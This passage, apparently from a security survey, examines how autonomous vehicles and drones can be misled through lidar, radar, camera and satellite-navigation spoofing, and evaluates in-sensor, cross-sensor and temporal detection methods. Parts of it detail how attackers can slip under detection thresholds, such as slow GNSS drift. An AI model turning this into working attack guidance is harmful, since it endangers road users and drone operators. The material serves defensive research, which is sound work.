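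Hallyburton and colleagues evaluated more than 75 million attack scenarios, using recorded driving data for the detection tests. They used existing laser equipment to check that the attack was physically feasible. In a driving simulator, they maintained false lidar points over time and misled the tracking and control of Baidu's Apollo system. The attack targets the lidar with laser light, so the results are evidence about fusion and not about radio interference.

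False radar echoes may have a similar advantage, because a phantom from a single transmitter appears in the transmitter's direction. If the transmitter is in a car ahead, the camera also shows a car in that direction. This could make a fusion system more likely to accept the phantom, although Vennam and colleagues did not test this.

### Making two sensors agree

An attacker can also try to deceive both sensors at once. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated an attacker who projects an infrared image for the camera and adds matching points to the lidar data. They inserted pictures of cars or pedestrians and matching clusters of lidar points into 400 recorded scenes, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle, without using attack hardware. The detector reported 342 of the 400 phantoms (85.5%), including 88% of the cars and 83% of the pedestrians.

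It is unclear how much the agreement between the sensors contributed to this result, because the team did not repeat the test with only the lidar data changed. That test matters because Hallyburton and colleagues classify the detector, PointPillars, as using lidar alone. Khan and Hasan describe a version that receives lidar points with image features attached, but the false points could have produced most of the detections by themselves. The study shows that the detector accepts realistic false data, but it is weaker evidence that matching false data in two sensors defeats fusion.

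A real attack would also be much harder than the simulation. The attacker would need to know the relative position of the camera and lidar, deliver both signals within tens of milliseconds of each other and keep adjusting them as the car moved. Khan and colleagues, who tried the idea on a single scene in their survey, add that car cameras have infrared filters, so the projector would need far more power. Like the frustum attack, the simulation provides evidence about fusion but not about radio interference, which is only one of the suggested ways to insert the lidar points.

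Fusion can fail even when every reading is true, if one arrives late. Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in a recorded scene and left the camera data unchanged. The fusion model BEVFusion then missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 14 metres in one second, so the two sensors describe different situations. An attacker who slows one sensor's processing doesn't need to control the position of any particular object.

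### Obstacles in real driving systems

Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that many attacks would be difficult to carry out on a road. Weather, light and sensor noise make the injected error less precise, and attackers rarely know the victim's exact equipment and software. The error is also hard to maintain. In an earlier study, misleading prediction for six frames was much harder than for one.

Real software also differs from the simplified systems researchers often build by connecting a detector, a tracker and a prediction model. Apollo uses the neural prediction model from one earlier attack only if the other vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, it relies mainly on the lanes. It also smooths the paths of detected objects and may skip prediction for objects moving too slowly. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out could therefore work against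 a simplified system but have no effect on Apollo.

A misread sign or a delayed detection causes harm only when the road layout and the movement of other vehicles make it dangerous, so an attacker has to create such a situation or wait for one. A phantom object directly ahead, by contrast, gives the planner an obvious reason to brake.

However, an attacker may not need to create or hide an object at all. Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested two subtler errors on recorded scenes:

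- **A changing label.** They switched the label of a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle". The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and, after half a second, deleted the car's track. The new track was too short for prediction, so the system temporarily had no predicted path for a vehicle that it could still detect.
- **A false position of the victim's own car.** They shifted it by less than a metre, which moved all other vehicles in the system's estimate of the surroundings. Prediction then wrongly expected one of them to accelerate towards the victim.

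The team inserted both errors directly into the software and presented them as proofs of concept. Radio interference can cause the first kind of error, at least in bench tests, where the purple stripes that Jiang and colleagues produced also changed labels. But their study did not test whether one label would stay wrong for half a second.

### End-to-end driving models

The evidence so far comes from systems with separate stages, not from end-to-end models, which drive directly from sensor data. Ju and colleagues name examples including UniAD, VAD and Nvidia's Alpamayo, which combines visual perception, reasoning and the choice of actions in one model. They argue that such models still need a consistent view of surrounding traffic over time, so a lasting error would remain dangerous. This is plausible, but they did not test an end-to-end model.

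It is therefore uncertain whether an end-to-end model would be easier or harder to mislead. It may have learned to ignore a brief disturbance, much as a tracker does, or it may react to a corrupted frame that a tracker would have rejected. The success rates of attacks on detectors can't settle this, because the model's driving may not depend on the boxes and labels that those attacks change. Researchers would have to corrupt the sensor data while the model drives in a closed loop, and compare its steering and braking with those from a run on clean data.

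## Checks inside the sensor

The later stages of a driving system can remove some false readings, but by then those readings look like ordinary measurements. Designers know the correct value of a few signals inside the sensor, whatever the scene. A camera's covered pixels should be dark, its images should have a fixed number of rows, and a radar should receive no echo of a sweep it did not send.

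### Why the image is poor evidence

A pixel with a brightness of 180 may show a white van, or a grey van plus interference. Zhang and colleagues consider this ambiguity one of the main obstacles to detection, because light, texture and movement also change pixel values constantly. Coloured bands in an image look suspicious, but striped barriers and neon signs can produce them too.

While reproducing the attack, the team saw bright and coloured spots in parts of the image that should have been dark. A dark area would therefore be a good place to check for the attack, but a street at noon may not contain one.

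### Covered pixels

Many image sensors have a few columns of pixels at the edge, called optically black pixels, that sit under an opaque layer but otherwise work like the rest. The camera uses them to measure its own electronic noise, which it then subtracts from the image.

In bench tests, the covered pixels had an average value of 16 without an attack, and none exceeded 100. During attacks the average rose only to 24, but the highest value in each image averaged 680. Interference therefore appears as scattered bright spots, which an average over all the covered pixels would partly hide.

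The check raises an alarm if the value *K* of a covered pixel exceeds a threshold *θ*. Let *N*(*x*) be the probability that noise alone stays at or below *x*. If interference adds *δ* to the value, one row escapes detection with probability *N*(*θ* − *δ*), and *r* rows all escape with probability

*N*(*θ* − *δ*)<sup>*r*</sup>

If a single row escapes 90% of the time, 50 rows all escape only about 0.5% of the time.

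This calculation assumes the rows are independent, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an approximation. The noise may be independent from row to row, but the same radio wave hits every row. A signal that disturbs the cable strongly and the covered pixels weakly will probably do so in row after row. In the extreme case, 50 rows provide no more evidence than one, and the attacker still escapes detection 90% of the time.

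The same objection applies more strongly to the paper's estimate for a whole second of video. The team calculates that if the check misses 2.7% of attacked images, the chance of missing 30 in a row is about 10<sup>−47</sup>. This assumes that each miss is independent, but if neither the antenna nor the camera has moved, a signal that escapes detection in one image is likely to escape it in the next.

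Checking many rows also produces more false alarms. If a clean row stays below the threshold 99.99% of the time, a clean image with 1,944 independent rows still has an 18% chance of causing a false alarm. The designer has to raise the threshold, which lets weaker interference through.

The table shows the results for four sensors when the check uses the spread of the covered pixels' values instead of single values. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the check misses attacks as often as it raises false alarms.

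| Sensor | Columns of covered pixels | AUC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 16 | 99.6% | 0.027 |
| IMX219 | 16 | 98.0% | 0.042 |
| IMX708 | 4 | 99.2% | 0.009 |
| IMX378 | 4 | 99.1% | 0.012 |

The paper's summary gives an AUC of up to 99.6% and an equal error rate as low as 0.027, although two of the sensors had lower equal error rates. At a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, a camera that records 30 images a second would raise a false alarm roughly every 1.2 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest a majority vote over several images, which would remove isolated errors. They appear to have chosen each threshold using the same images they used to measure the errors, so the check may do somewhat worse on new images.

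The method needs little computing power, taking 0.135 milliseconds per image on a hobbyist computer. A neural network made almost no mistakes but needed 100 to 200 milliseconds per image, too slow to check every image at 30 images a second.

All of these results come from bench tests. With the antenna 20 centimetres away, the largest distance tested, the stripes disappeared and the covered pixels returned to normal. Encouragingly, with weaker signals at close range, the covered pixels still reacted when the stripes were barely visible. However, the attack signal was a simple steady wave, and the team did not try to design one that would leave the covered pixels unaffected. The tests covered sensor temperatures from 14 to 50 °C, but a camera behind a windscreen in summer can get hotter.

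Manufacturers rarely give outsiders access to the real covered pixels, so the team covered ordinary ones with opaque material. This is a reasonable substitute, but it does not show where a production camera would run the check. If the chip checked the covered pixels before sending the image, it would miss interference that enters the cable afterwards.

The check may not work on CCD sensors, because interference can change individual pixels in them. An attacker precise enough to draw a car into the image could presumably leave the covered pixels unchanged.

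### Lost rows and error counters

Interference on the cable leaves a second trace in the form of damaged rows of image data. In the attack that produced purple stripes, the receiver detected these rows but discarded them and closed the gaps, which hid the evidence. Some cameras count failed checksums and missing rows, but their software may not pass these counts to the driving system.

Such a count can be strong evidence of an attack. A hypothetical camera that records 30 images a second, each with 2,000 rows, and whose cable normally damages one row in ten million, would lose a row about every three minutes. If the errors are independent, three lost rows in the same image should occur by chance only about once in 800 years. The count does not prove an attack, because a loose connector can also damage several rows at once. At first the cause hardly matters for the vehicle, because the image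 is unreliable either way.

Better error handling could also limit the damage. If the software left a marked gap where the row was missing, the rows below would stay in place and keep their correct colours.

The counter would miss the bands in *Rainbow Artifacts*, which appeared without any lost rows. The covered pixels might reveal those bands, but they can't replace the counter, because a discarded row's covered pixels are lost with it.

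### Testing echoes with a challenge

Radar and lidar transmit their own signals, so they can test what comes back. In a method called challenge and response, the sensor changes its transmission unpredictably and checks whether the echoes change accordingly.

The simplest challenge is for the radar to skip a sweep at random and keep listening. No real object can return an echo of a sweep that the radar did not send. If the radar skips 5% of its sweeps and an attacker transmits a false echo for every sweep it expects, the chance that the attacker goes undetected for 256 sweeps is 0.95<sup>256</sup>, or about one in 500,000.

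Pausing the radar and listening for signals works against attackers who predict the next sweep, as Hunt and colleagues did. It fails against the device built by Vennam and colleagues, which only returns what it receives and therefore stops when the radar does. A signal during the pause may also come from another car's radar, so the system needs more than one such signal before it flags a possible attack.

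A radar can also vary the sweeps themselves. Komissarov and Wool propose giving each sweep a random starting phase that only the radar knows. The radar subtracts this phase from the echoes before combining them. Over 256 sweeps, the echoes of a real object add up to 256 times the amplitude of one. Fake echoes based on predicting the sweeps have the wrong phases and add up to only about 16 times the amplitude of one, which reduces the phantom's peak power to about 1/256. However, any inaccuracy in setting the phase adds to the measurement error.

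*Who is in Control?* describes a radar that varies the starting phase and starting frequency of its sweeps, and reports 98.9% accuracy in detecting spoofing on an experimental system. A random phase alone does not expose a device that returns the radar's own signal at a shifted frequency, because the copy has the same phase. The study also lists the sweep rate as a setting to vary, which could help against such a device.

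The invented radar sweeps 10 MHz per microsecond, so raising the returned frequency by 2 MHz moves the phantom 30 metres. If the radar switches to 8 MHz per microsecond, the same 2 MHz shift moves it 37.5 metres, and the phantom jumps by 7.5 metres. A real car's measured position would not change, because the frequency difference of its echo shrinks along with the sweep rate. To keep the phantom in place, the attacker would have to measure the new rate and adjust the shift almost immediately.

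Some variations make the radar less accurate. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* points out that the width of the sweep determines how finely the radar separates objects, and its duration determines how fresh the measurement is. For a sweep of width *B*, the smallest separation is

Δ*d* = *c* / 2*B*

A sweep of 1 GHz can separate objects 15 centimetres apart, while a sweep of 250 MHz can separate them only if they are at least 60 centimetres apart. Varying the starting phase does not reduce the resolution.

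### How fast radar attackers can adapt

Randomly changing a radar's settings helps only if the changes are faster than the attacker can follow. *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* (Graff and Humphreys, 2023) describes how an attacker could estimate an unknown radar's settings by listening to its signal. The attacker must then keep correcting for clock errors and the movement of both vehicles, which is difficult with ordinary radar equipment. The method worked in simulation. Hunt and colleagues needed to observe six measurement cycles before attacking, so a radar that changed its settings every cycle would make their estimates useless.

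An attacker who copies the signal doesn't need to estimate its settings. Since the 1990s, military jammers have used digital memories to record a radar signal and replay it almost perfectly (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025, *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*). But the memory stores the signal's phase in discrete steps, which adds faint frequencies that the original lacks, and a radar can look for them.

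Randomisation also does little against noise, which still hid the real car when Hunt and colleagues varied their radar's timing.

### Lidar fingerprints and raw waveforms

Lidars can also vary the timing of their pulses at random, which makes their scan pattern unpredictable. An attacker needs to know that pattern in advance to draw a chosen shape. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which describes an attack that injects false points to mislead a vehicle about its position, recommends lidars with random timing as an effective defence.

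Some commercial lidars send pairs of pulses separated by a random interval and accept only echoes with the same interval. An attacker who only wants to hide objects can flood the lidar with rapid laser pulses, some of which can pass this test by chance. If 30 false pulses arrive while the lidar is waiting for echoes, they form 435 pairs. If each pair has a 2% chance of matching the expected interval, about nine will pass. In 2025, researchers published an attack on this kind of timing fingerprint and demonstrated it at high speed and long distance.

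The lidar chip in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC* adds a random ratio between the strengths of the two pulses. Both pulses hit the same object and weaken by the same factor, so a real echo keeps the ratio. If one false pair in 20 has the right ratio, the expected number of false matches in the example falls from nine to less than one.

In an indoor test with a pedestrian figure 40 metres away, the attack erased every point without the new check, while 73% survived with it. The chip did not yet perform the check itself, so the team scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards. The check also does not stop an attacker who returns the lidar's own pulses, because these have the correct interval and ratio.

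A lidar may be able to recover points lost to jamming as well as reject false ones. It records how the incoming light changes over time, picks the strongest peak and normally discards the rest. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* that the real echo often remains in the discarded data. Modern lidars receive light from several directions at once. The attacker's light reaches all the receivers in the same pattern, while real echoes arrive at different times from different objects.

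Subtracting the shared pattern left some attack pulses behind and produced many errors, so the team trained a neural network on simulated data alone to mark the attack pulses. With a production-ready lidar, the network recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests. Radio interference might also affect several receivers in the same way, but the team tested only laser attacks.

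### Detecting false satellite signals

A satellite navigation receiver doesn't transmit, so it can't send the satellites a challenge. Galileo, the European system, now lets receivers verify that the data in its navigation messages is genuine. This stops an attacker from forging the data. The attacker can still record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it with a delay, which changes the calculated position.

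The vehicle's own small movements provide a better test. A receiver can measure changes in its distance from a satellite to within millimetres by tracking the phase of the satellite's radio wave, which has a wavelength of about 19 centimetres for the main GPS signal. When a car hits a bump, its antenna rises by a few centimetres, and a motion sensor registers the jolt. An attacker cannot predict that movement well enough to reproduce it in the false signals.

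Clements, Yoder and Humphreys (2022), in *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles*, turned this into an alarm. Their software predicts the phases from the motion sensor, calculates the mismatch *ε* with the measured phases, and adds up the last ten results, which cover two seconds:

Ψ = *ε*<sub>1</sub> + *ε*<sub>2</sub> + … + *ε*<sub>10</sub>

It reports spoofing if Ψ exceeds a threshold.

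The team recorded real drives in Austin, Texas, and simulated the attack in the recordings. They replaced the satellite measurements with genuine ones from a moment 0.05 to 0.15 seconds away. This represents a worst case in which the attacker cancels all the real signals and transmits each false one from the direction of its satellite, so only the small movements are wrong. The attack began as the car pulled away from a traffic light, and it shifted the car's measured position by 0.5 to 2 metres over ten seconds.

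The test detected all three versions of the attack within two seconds with a consumer-grade motion sensor, and within one second with a better industrial sensor. Both times are short compared with the attack by Shen and colleagues, which took just under 35 seconds on average. According to Clements and colleagues, earlier tests that compared positions instead of phases needed 15 seconds or even three minutes to detect an obvious attack.

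The result depends heavily on the surroundings. The threshold was the highest value of Ψ in normal driving on moderately built-up streets. Among tall buildings, reflected signals cause larger mismatches and require a higher threshold. With the higher threshold, the cheap sensor would have detected only the crudest of the three attacks, and the better sensor would have missed the subtlest. The method also needs a receiver accurate to centimetres and corrections from a reference station. In 2022, commercial passenger cars did not combine these with motion sensors in this way.

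*Consumer INS Coupled with Carrier Phase Measurements for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Johansson, Spanghero and Papadimitratos, 2025) describes a method that tests where the signals come from, without needing a reference station. If the antenna moves 5 centimetres towards one satellite, the phase of that satellite's signal changes by about a quarter of a cycle, while the phase of a signal from a satellite at right angles to the movement hardly changes. If all the signals come from one transmitter, their phases change together.

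The team tested the method in the laboratory and at Jammertest 2024, an event in Norway where authorities permit live spoofing. They report up to 90% accuracy with motion sensors like those in phones, but average performance appears weaker. By the published counts, the method recognised spoofing in 61% to 85% of the conclusive measurements in six shielded laboratory tests. In six outdoor tests without an attacker, it raised false alarms in 7% to 21% of the conclusive measurements. Many other measurements were inconclusive because the antenna had not moved enough, so the method may give no result for a car on a smooth road or waiting at a light.

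An attacker who knows the vehicle's acceleration almost in real time can evade some motion-based checks, according to an article in the trade magazine Inside GNSS. The attacker slowly shifts the reported position while keeping the acceleration error below the alarm threshold. A device hidden in the car could transmit the acceleration to the attacker, but the delay may still expose the attack on a rough road.

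### Shielding and filtering

These checks detect interference, whereas shielding and filtering reduce how much gets in. Jiang, Long and colleagues note that metal cases and good grounding generally let in less interference than plastic cases without proper grounding. If a shield reduces the incoming power by a factor of 100, an attacker at the same distance needs 100 times the power. With the same transmitter, the range would fall to about a tenth under the inverse-square law, for example from 50 centimetres to 5. This would be an obstacle for a roadside attacker but a smaller one for someone who can attach a transmitter to the camera.

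A filter works well when the true signal changes much more slowly than the interference. A lidar's temperature changes over seconds, so a filter can remove rapid swings without losing anything useful. The filter has to come before any amplifier, because an amplifier can turn a strong radio wave into a steady false voltage that passes through later filters. On a camera cable, a filter that blocked all fast signals would also block the image, because the cable carries data at high speed.

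Jiang, Long and colleagues warn that many proposed protections against deliberate interference lack convincing tests or practical use, and may create a false sense of security. Neither measure can solve the problem for radar and satellite receivers, because their antennas must accept the same frequencies the attacker uses. Designers can make a satellite antenna less sensitive towards the horizon, where a roadside transmitter's signal comes from, but the receiver then also loses some low satellites.

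## Checks between sensors and over time

A false reading can pass every check inside its own sensor and still contradict other sensors, earlier readings or the laws of physics. A consistency check tests for such contradictions. It can work without information about how the attacker produced the reading, but it needs other data that the attacker has not falsified.

### The residual test

The simplest check compares a measurement with the value that the system expected, which may come from another sensor or from a prediction based on earlier readings. Engineers call the difference the residual. A residual of 12 metres may be normal for a coarse sensor and almost impossible for a precise one, so the test scales it by the uncertainty of both values, like the outlier test in Baidu's Apollo:

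*D* = (*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>)² / (*σ*<sub>1</sub>² + *σ*<sub>2</sub>²)

Suppose a radar reports a car at 40 metres and a camera reports it at 52, with standard deviations of 1 metre and 3 metres. The squared difference divided by the sum of the variances is 144 / 10 = 14.4. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this value exceeds 6.63 for only 1% of unspoofed pairs of readings, so the check raises an alarm. If the camera reports 42 metres, the value is 0.4 and the pair passes. The check allows a difference of up to about 8 metres, so an attacker can shift a reading by several metres without raising an alarm. If the camera were as accurate as the radar, the limit would be 3.6 metres.

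A false-alarm rate of 1% is also too high for driving, because at ten comparisons per second the check would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds for each object. A threshold of 15.1 would reduce this to about one every 17 minutes, but the 12-metre discrepancy would then not trigger an alarm.

To test several measurements together, the system replaces the single residual with a list *r* and the variance with a matrix *C* that also describes how the errors are related:

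*D* = *r*<sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*r*

Drone autopilots commonly use this version to reject implausible sensor data.

### Slow drift

If the expected value comes from a filter, an attacker can gradually move it. Take a filter that shifts its position estimate a tenth of the way towards each new measurement (*K* = 0.1). The attacker increases the false offset by *v* = 5 centimetres per reading. The estimate follows with a lag, and the residual settles at

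*r* = *v* / *K* = 0.5 metres

If the residual normally has a standard deviation of 1 metre, *D* is about 0.25, far below the threshold. After 100 readings, the estimate is 4.5 metres off. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) derives a related result for drones, in which the filter's own error and the size of the disturbance together limit the residual, so a small enough disturbance can remain statistically acceptable.

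Kim, Kara and colleagues moved a simulated drone tens of metres off its route without triggering the autopilot's residual test or a stricter one (*Requiem for a Drone*, 2024). They inserted the false values through the drone's software, which gave them more control than a radio attacker would have.

A detector can expose slow drift by adding up evidence. In the example, each residual is off by half a standard deviation. Over 100 readings, these offsets add up to 50 standard deviations, while independent noise typically adds up to only about 10. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, use a running sum that can't fall below zero:

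*a*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *ρa*<sub>t−1</sub> + *q*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *q*<sub>t</sub> is the amount by which the squared, scaled residual exceeds its normal level, and *ρ* determines how quickly old evidence loses weight. Normal readings bring the sum back towards zero. When the team removed this sum, the detector recognised 12% of spoofed readings, down from 84.8%, and its average delay before an alarm rose from 3.5 to 166 seconds.

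A satellite receiver can apply the same idea to its clock, since false signals may disturb the clock's drift. For a stationary receiver, *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) describes a test that combines the scaled changes in clock drift over many readings.

In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, Park and Yoo (2026) simulated eight drones running real autopilot software. A false position that drifted by 20 centimetres per second moved all eight about 10 metres off course, and no built-in alarm went off. A separate monitor that analysed the recorded residuals afterwards detected all 20 attack runs at every speed tested, from 2 to 20 centimetres per second. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack, but ten runs are too few to establish the false-alarm rate.

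### Voting and interval fusion

When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the system can't tell which. With a third sensor, it can take a vote. Interval fusion does this for measurements with a margin of error. Suppose a radar places a car between 39 and 41 metres away, a lidar between 40 and 42, and a camera between 51 and 53. If at most *f* of the *n* sensors are wrong, Marzullo's algorithm finds every region where at least *n* − *f* intervals overlap, and returns the smallest interval that contains all these regions. If at most one of the three sensors here is wrong, the result is 40 to 41 metres.

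*Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011) points out that the method can be unstable. If the camera's interval started at 42.1 metres, the answer would still be 40 to 41 metres. If it started at 41.9, it would overlap slightly with the lidar's, and the answer would jump to 40 to 42. An alternative takes the (*f* + 1)th largest lower end and the (*f* + 1)th smallest upper end. This gives 40 to 42 metres in both cases, which is less precise but more stable.

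Voting works only if fewer than half of the sensors are false. *Secure Estimation and Attack Isolation for Connected and Automated Driving* (2021) gives an argument for this limit. Suppose two different distances could each explain the same readings if at most *q* of the *N* sensors were false. Then at most 2*q* sensors are false in one explanation or the other. If 2*q* is less than *N*, at least one sensor is accurate in both. Apart from noise, its reading can match only one distance, so the two distances can't both be possible. But if two of four sensors report 40 metres and the other two report 52, the readings alone can't show which distance is right.

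*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) proposes a method that examines every group of *N* − *q* sensors, selects the group whose readings agree best and averages those readings. Every such group contains at least one uncompromised sensor, so a false reading in the selected group can't be far from an uncompromised sensor's reading.

An honest majority of sensors doesn't guarantee a precise answer. In a simulation with ten sensors, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that Marzullo's algorithm and a successor performed well as long as at most a third were faulty. Adding sensors doesn't remove the limit of one half. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* cites a proof that the error rate of a joint decision keeps falling exponentially only if fewer than half of the sensors are malicious.

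A car also lacks three independent measurements of many things that affect how it should drive. Neither radar nor lidar can detect whether a traffic light is red, so a majority vote among the sensors can't correct a camera that gets it wrong.

### One radio source, several sensors

Voting is most useful when sensors fail independently. If three independent sensors each give false readings 10% of the time, at least two are wrong at once only 2.8% of the time. If one transmitter disturbs all three together 10% of the time, the majority vote is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more sensors of the same kind doesn't help.

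The outcome of a vote between sensors depends on whether the false readings agree. In the drone experiments by Jang and colleagues, interference on one circuit board corrupted four types of motion and position sensors at once. Such erratic readings would probably contradict each other, so a voting system could detect the fault but would have no correct majority to fall back on. Satellite spoofing is more dangerous because three receivers on the same car can all report the same false position and outvote a correct position from the lidar. A designer should therefore count the three receivers as one vote.

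Many drone swarm defences compare the drones' reported positions with the distances the drones measure between each other. If an attacker shifts every reported position by the same distance in the same direction, the positions still match the measured distances. Park and Yoo tested one such check, which flagged 1 of 60 attacks (1.7%), a lower rate than its permitted false-alarm rate of 5%.

To recover the true positions, Park and Yoo gave some drones a reference that satellite spoofing can't change, such as a camera that recognises landmarks on the ground. In the simulation with eight drones, the four without their own reference had a median position error of 0.39 metres, compared with a satellite error of about 10 metres. In a separate test, the error was 0.31 metres when a quarter of the references were false and 2.27 metres when half were, consistent with the limit on voting.

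The reference itself may drift, which hides slow attacks. If it drifts by *γ* per second over a period *T*, a detector has to accept differences of up to *γT* as normal. In the worst case, the drift follows the attack and hides another *γT* of it. An attack that starts at time *t*<sub>s</sub> therefore has to exceed a speed of

*v* = 2*γ* / (1 − *t*<sub>s</sub> / *T*)

before the detector can notice it. With a drift of 1 centimetre per second and an attack that starts a quarter of the way through, this is 2.7 centimetres per second. Measurement noise raised the limit to about 4 in the simulation, so an attacker could move the swarm by up to 2.4 metres in a minute without an alarm.

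### Motion, shadows and context

A system can also check whether a reading is physically possible. A car that appears to jump 3 metres sideways in a tenth of a second would have to be moving sideways at 108 kilometres per hour. A motion check can reject such a jump, but it has less information to use when the phantom stands still. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) notes this weakness in a method that looks for the natural movement of real objects.

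Lidar data can be checked for shadows. A solid object blocks the laser, so there should be no points directly behind it. For example, a 1-metre-high object 10 metres from a lidar mounted at a height of 2 metres should leave a 10-metre gap on level ground. If the lidar still receives echoes from the road in that area, the object is probably a phantom. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) uses this check and argues that an attacker with a limited number of false points can't imitate a real shadow close to the lidar, where genuine objects return many points. The check is less reliable in crowded scenes, where a person standing in front of a car has no clear shadow.

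The same principle can reveal a hidden object. An attack may delete a car's points from the lidar data, but the car still blocks the laser and leaves a gap in the data behind it. Interference that deletes points across a wide area would make it hard to tell which gap belongs to a car, although so much missing data would itself be suspicious.

A system can also check whether a detected object fits its surroundings. When Jiang and colleagues disturbed a dashboard camera, the detector reported a train on the road. A system with a map could reject a train where there are no rails. But a strict rule would also reject real but rare objects, such as a boat that has fallen off a trailer. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, checks on space, time and context work best outdoors, where there are many details to compare.

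### Checks between vehicles

Miroslav Pajic of Duke University, who worked on the frustum attack, suggests that nearby cars could also compare what they detect, because a physical attack is unlikely to affect many cars at once (Butcher, 2022, *Researchers successfully fool vehicle lidar systems*). However, a malicious car could then send false data.

*All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) looks for such data by comparing the objects detected in successive frames. It divides the number of objects that appear in both frames by the total number of distinct objects in the two. This similarity was about 0.8 in normal driving and peaked at around 0.2 under three common attacks, which were easy to recognise because they disrupted the whole scene. If an attack removes just one of ten cars, the similarity is still 0.9, so the measure by itself would miss it.

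An attacker can also send false data that matches everything the receiving car sees and is false only about areas the car cannot see. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) reports that such attacks evaded existing defences in up to 100% of cases, on simulated and recorded driving data. A new check in the same paper, which tracks objects over time and adds up evidence about each sender, rejected more than 90% of these attacks.

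### Learned detectors and informed attackers

A designer can train a model to recognise inconsistencies instead of writing a rule for each one. The detector by Sabir and colleagues learns how the mismatch between satellite-derived positions and the vehicle's motion changes over time. The team trained it on part of one set of recorded drives, tested it on the rest, and then applied it unchanged to two other sets.

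| Recordings | Spoofed readings recognised | False alarms among normal readings | Attacks detected | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, unused part | 84.8% | 0.27% | 100% | 3.5 s |
| Second set | 95.4% | 1.3% | 75% | 19 s |
| Third set, one continuous drive | 83.0% | 12.7% | 100% | 35 s |

False alarms were almost fifty times as common on the third set as on the first. A conventional detector based on a Kalman filter also found both attacks in that drive, with an average delay of 25.5 seconds and no false alarms. One short drive is not enough to rank the two methods, but it shows that the learned detector may do much worse outside its training conditions. A delay of 35 seconds may also be too long, since the attack by Shen and colleagues took less time than that on average to push a car out of its lane.

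*AD²* (2026) applies a learned detector to cameras in end-to-end driving systems. The detector receives images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments, and learns how they normally fit together. Stripes in one camera's image would not appear in the same part of the scene in the next camera's image. The method is therefore promising against radio interference, even if the signal reaches all three cameras, because the stripes would have to line up with the scene in each image to escape detection.

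An attacker who knows the check can try to satisfy it. *FlyTrap* (2025), an attack on camera-guided drones, aims for consistency across space and time so that it can pass such defences. In the swarm simulation, an attacker who drifted slowly at first and then faster delayed detection by a factor of 5.7. Ju and colleagues, whose camouflage pattern produced smooth false movements, conclude that sensor fusion and checks over time reduce this weakness but do not remove it.

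Checks between sensors have the same problem, because some attacks, such as the phantoms Khan and Hasan simulated, keep two sensors in agreement. In their survey, Khan and colleagues found no defences that account for such agreement between sensors, and little testing in real conditions.

### The limit: a perfect forgery

A check that sees only one sensor's measurements can't reject a false measurement that is identical to a true one. It receives the same input in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. If forgeries vary in the same way as genuine measurements, then

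*P*(alarm | forged) = *P*(alarm | genuine)

A check with a false-alarm rate of 1% would detect only 1% of these forgeries. Lowering the threshold would raise the detection and false-alarm rates equally, and more training data would not help. The same limits apply to checks over time if the attacker forges the entire sequence correctly.

The defender therefore needs information from outside the measurement. A second sensor can provide it if the attacker can't forge both readings, and so can an active test, such as the random challenges for radar and lidar. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) describes how to make each challenge harder to notice, so that the attacker reacts too late. *NoiSense* (2017) proposes a separate device that sends the sensor a known disturbance. A replayed recording would not contain the latest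 disturbance, so the system could recognise it as old.

Forgeries are rarely perfect. Kortz and colleagues counted a forged Wi-Fi signal as successful only if it was as close to the original recording as 99% of repeated measurements of an unchanged scene. A forged clap across all 16 antenna links failed this test because its error had about 28 times the energy of the usual difference between repeated measurements. But a real defender has no original recording to compare with, and two real claps differ by much more than the sensor's noise, so this forgery might still succeed. Kortz and colleagues recommend comparing more links, reducing the sensor's noise and switching to frequencies that the attacker's panel can't reflect properly.

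Forgeries are also hard to sustain, as a second swarm study illustrates. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, simulated an attacker who uses one transmitter per satellite, each a few kilometres away, to shift all the drones together. The forged signals keep the formation almost intact, but they come from much too close. A signal from a transmitter at distance *d* reaches a drone at distance *q* from the swarm's centre, measured across the line of sight, with an extra path of

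*q*² / 2*d*

For a drone 45 metres from the centre of the group and a transmitter 5 kilometres away, the curvature of the wavefront adds 20 centimetres to the signal's path. For a real satellite, it adds far less than a millimetre. The attacker can delay the signal, but the delay affects every drone equally, so it can't cancel the differences between them.

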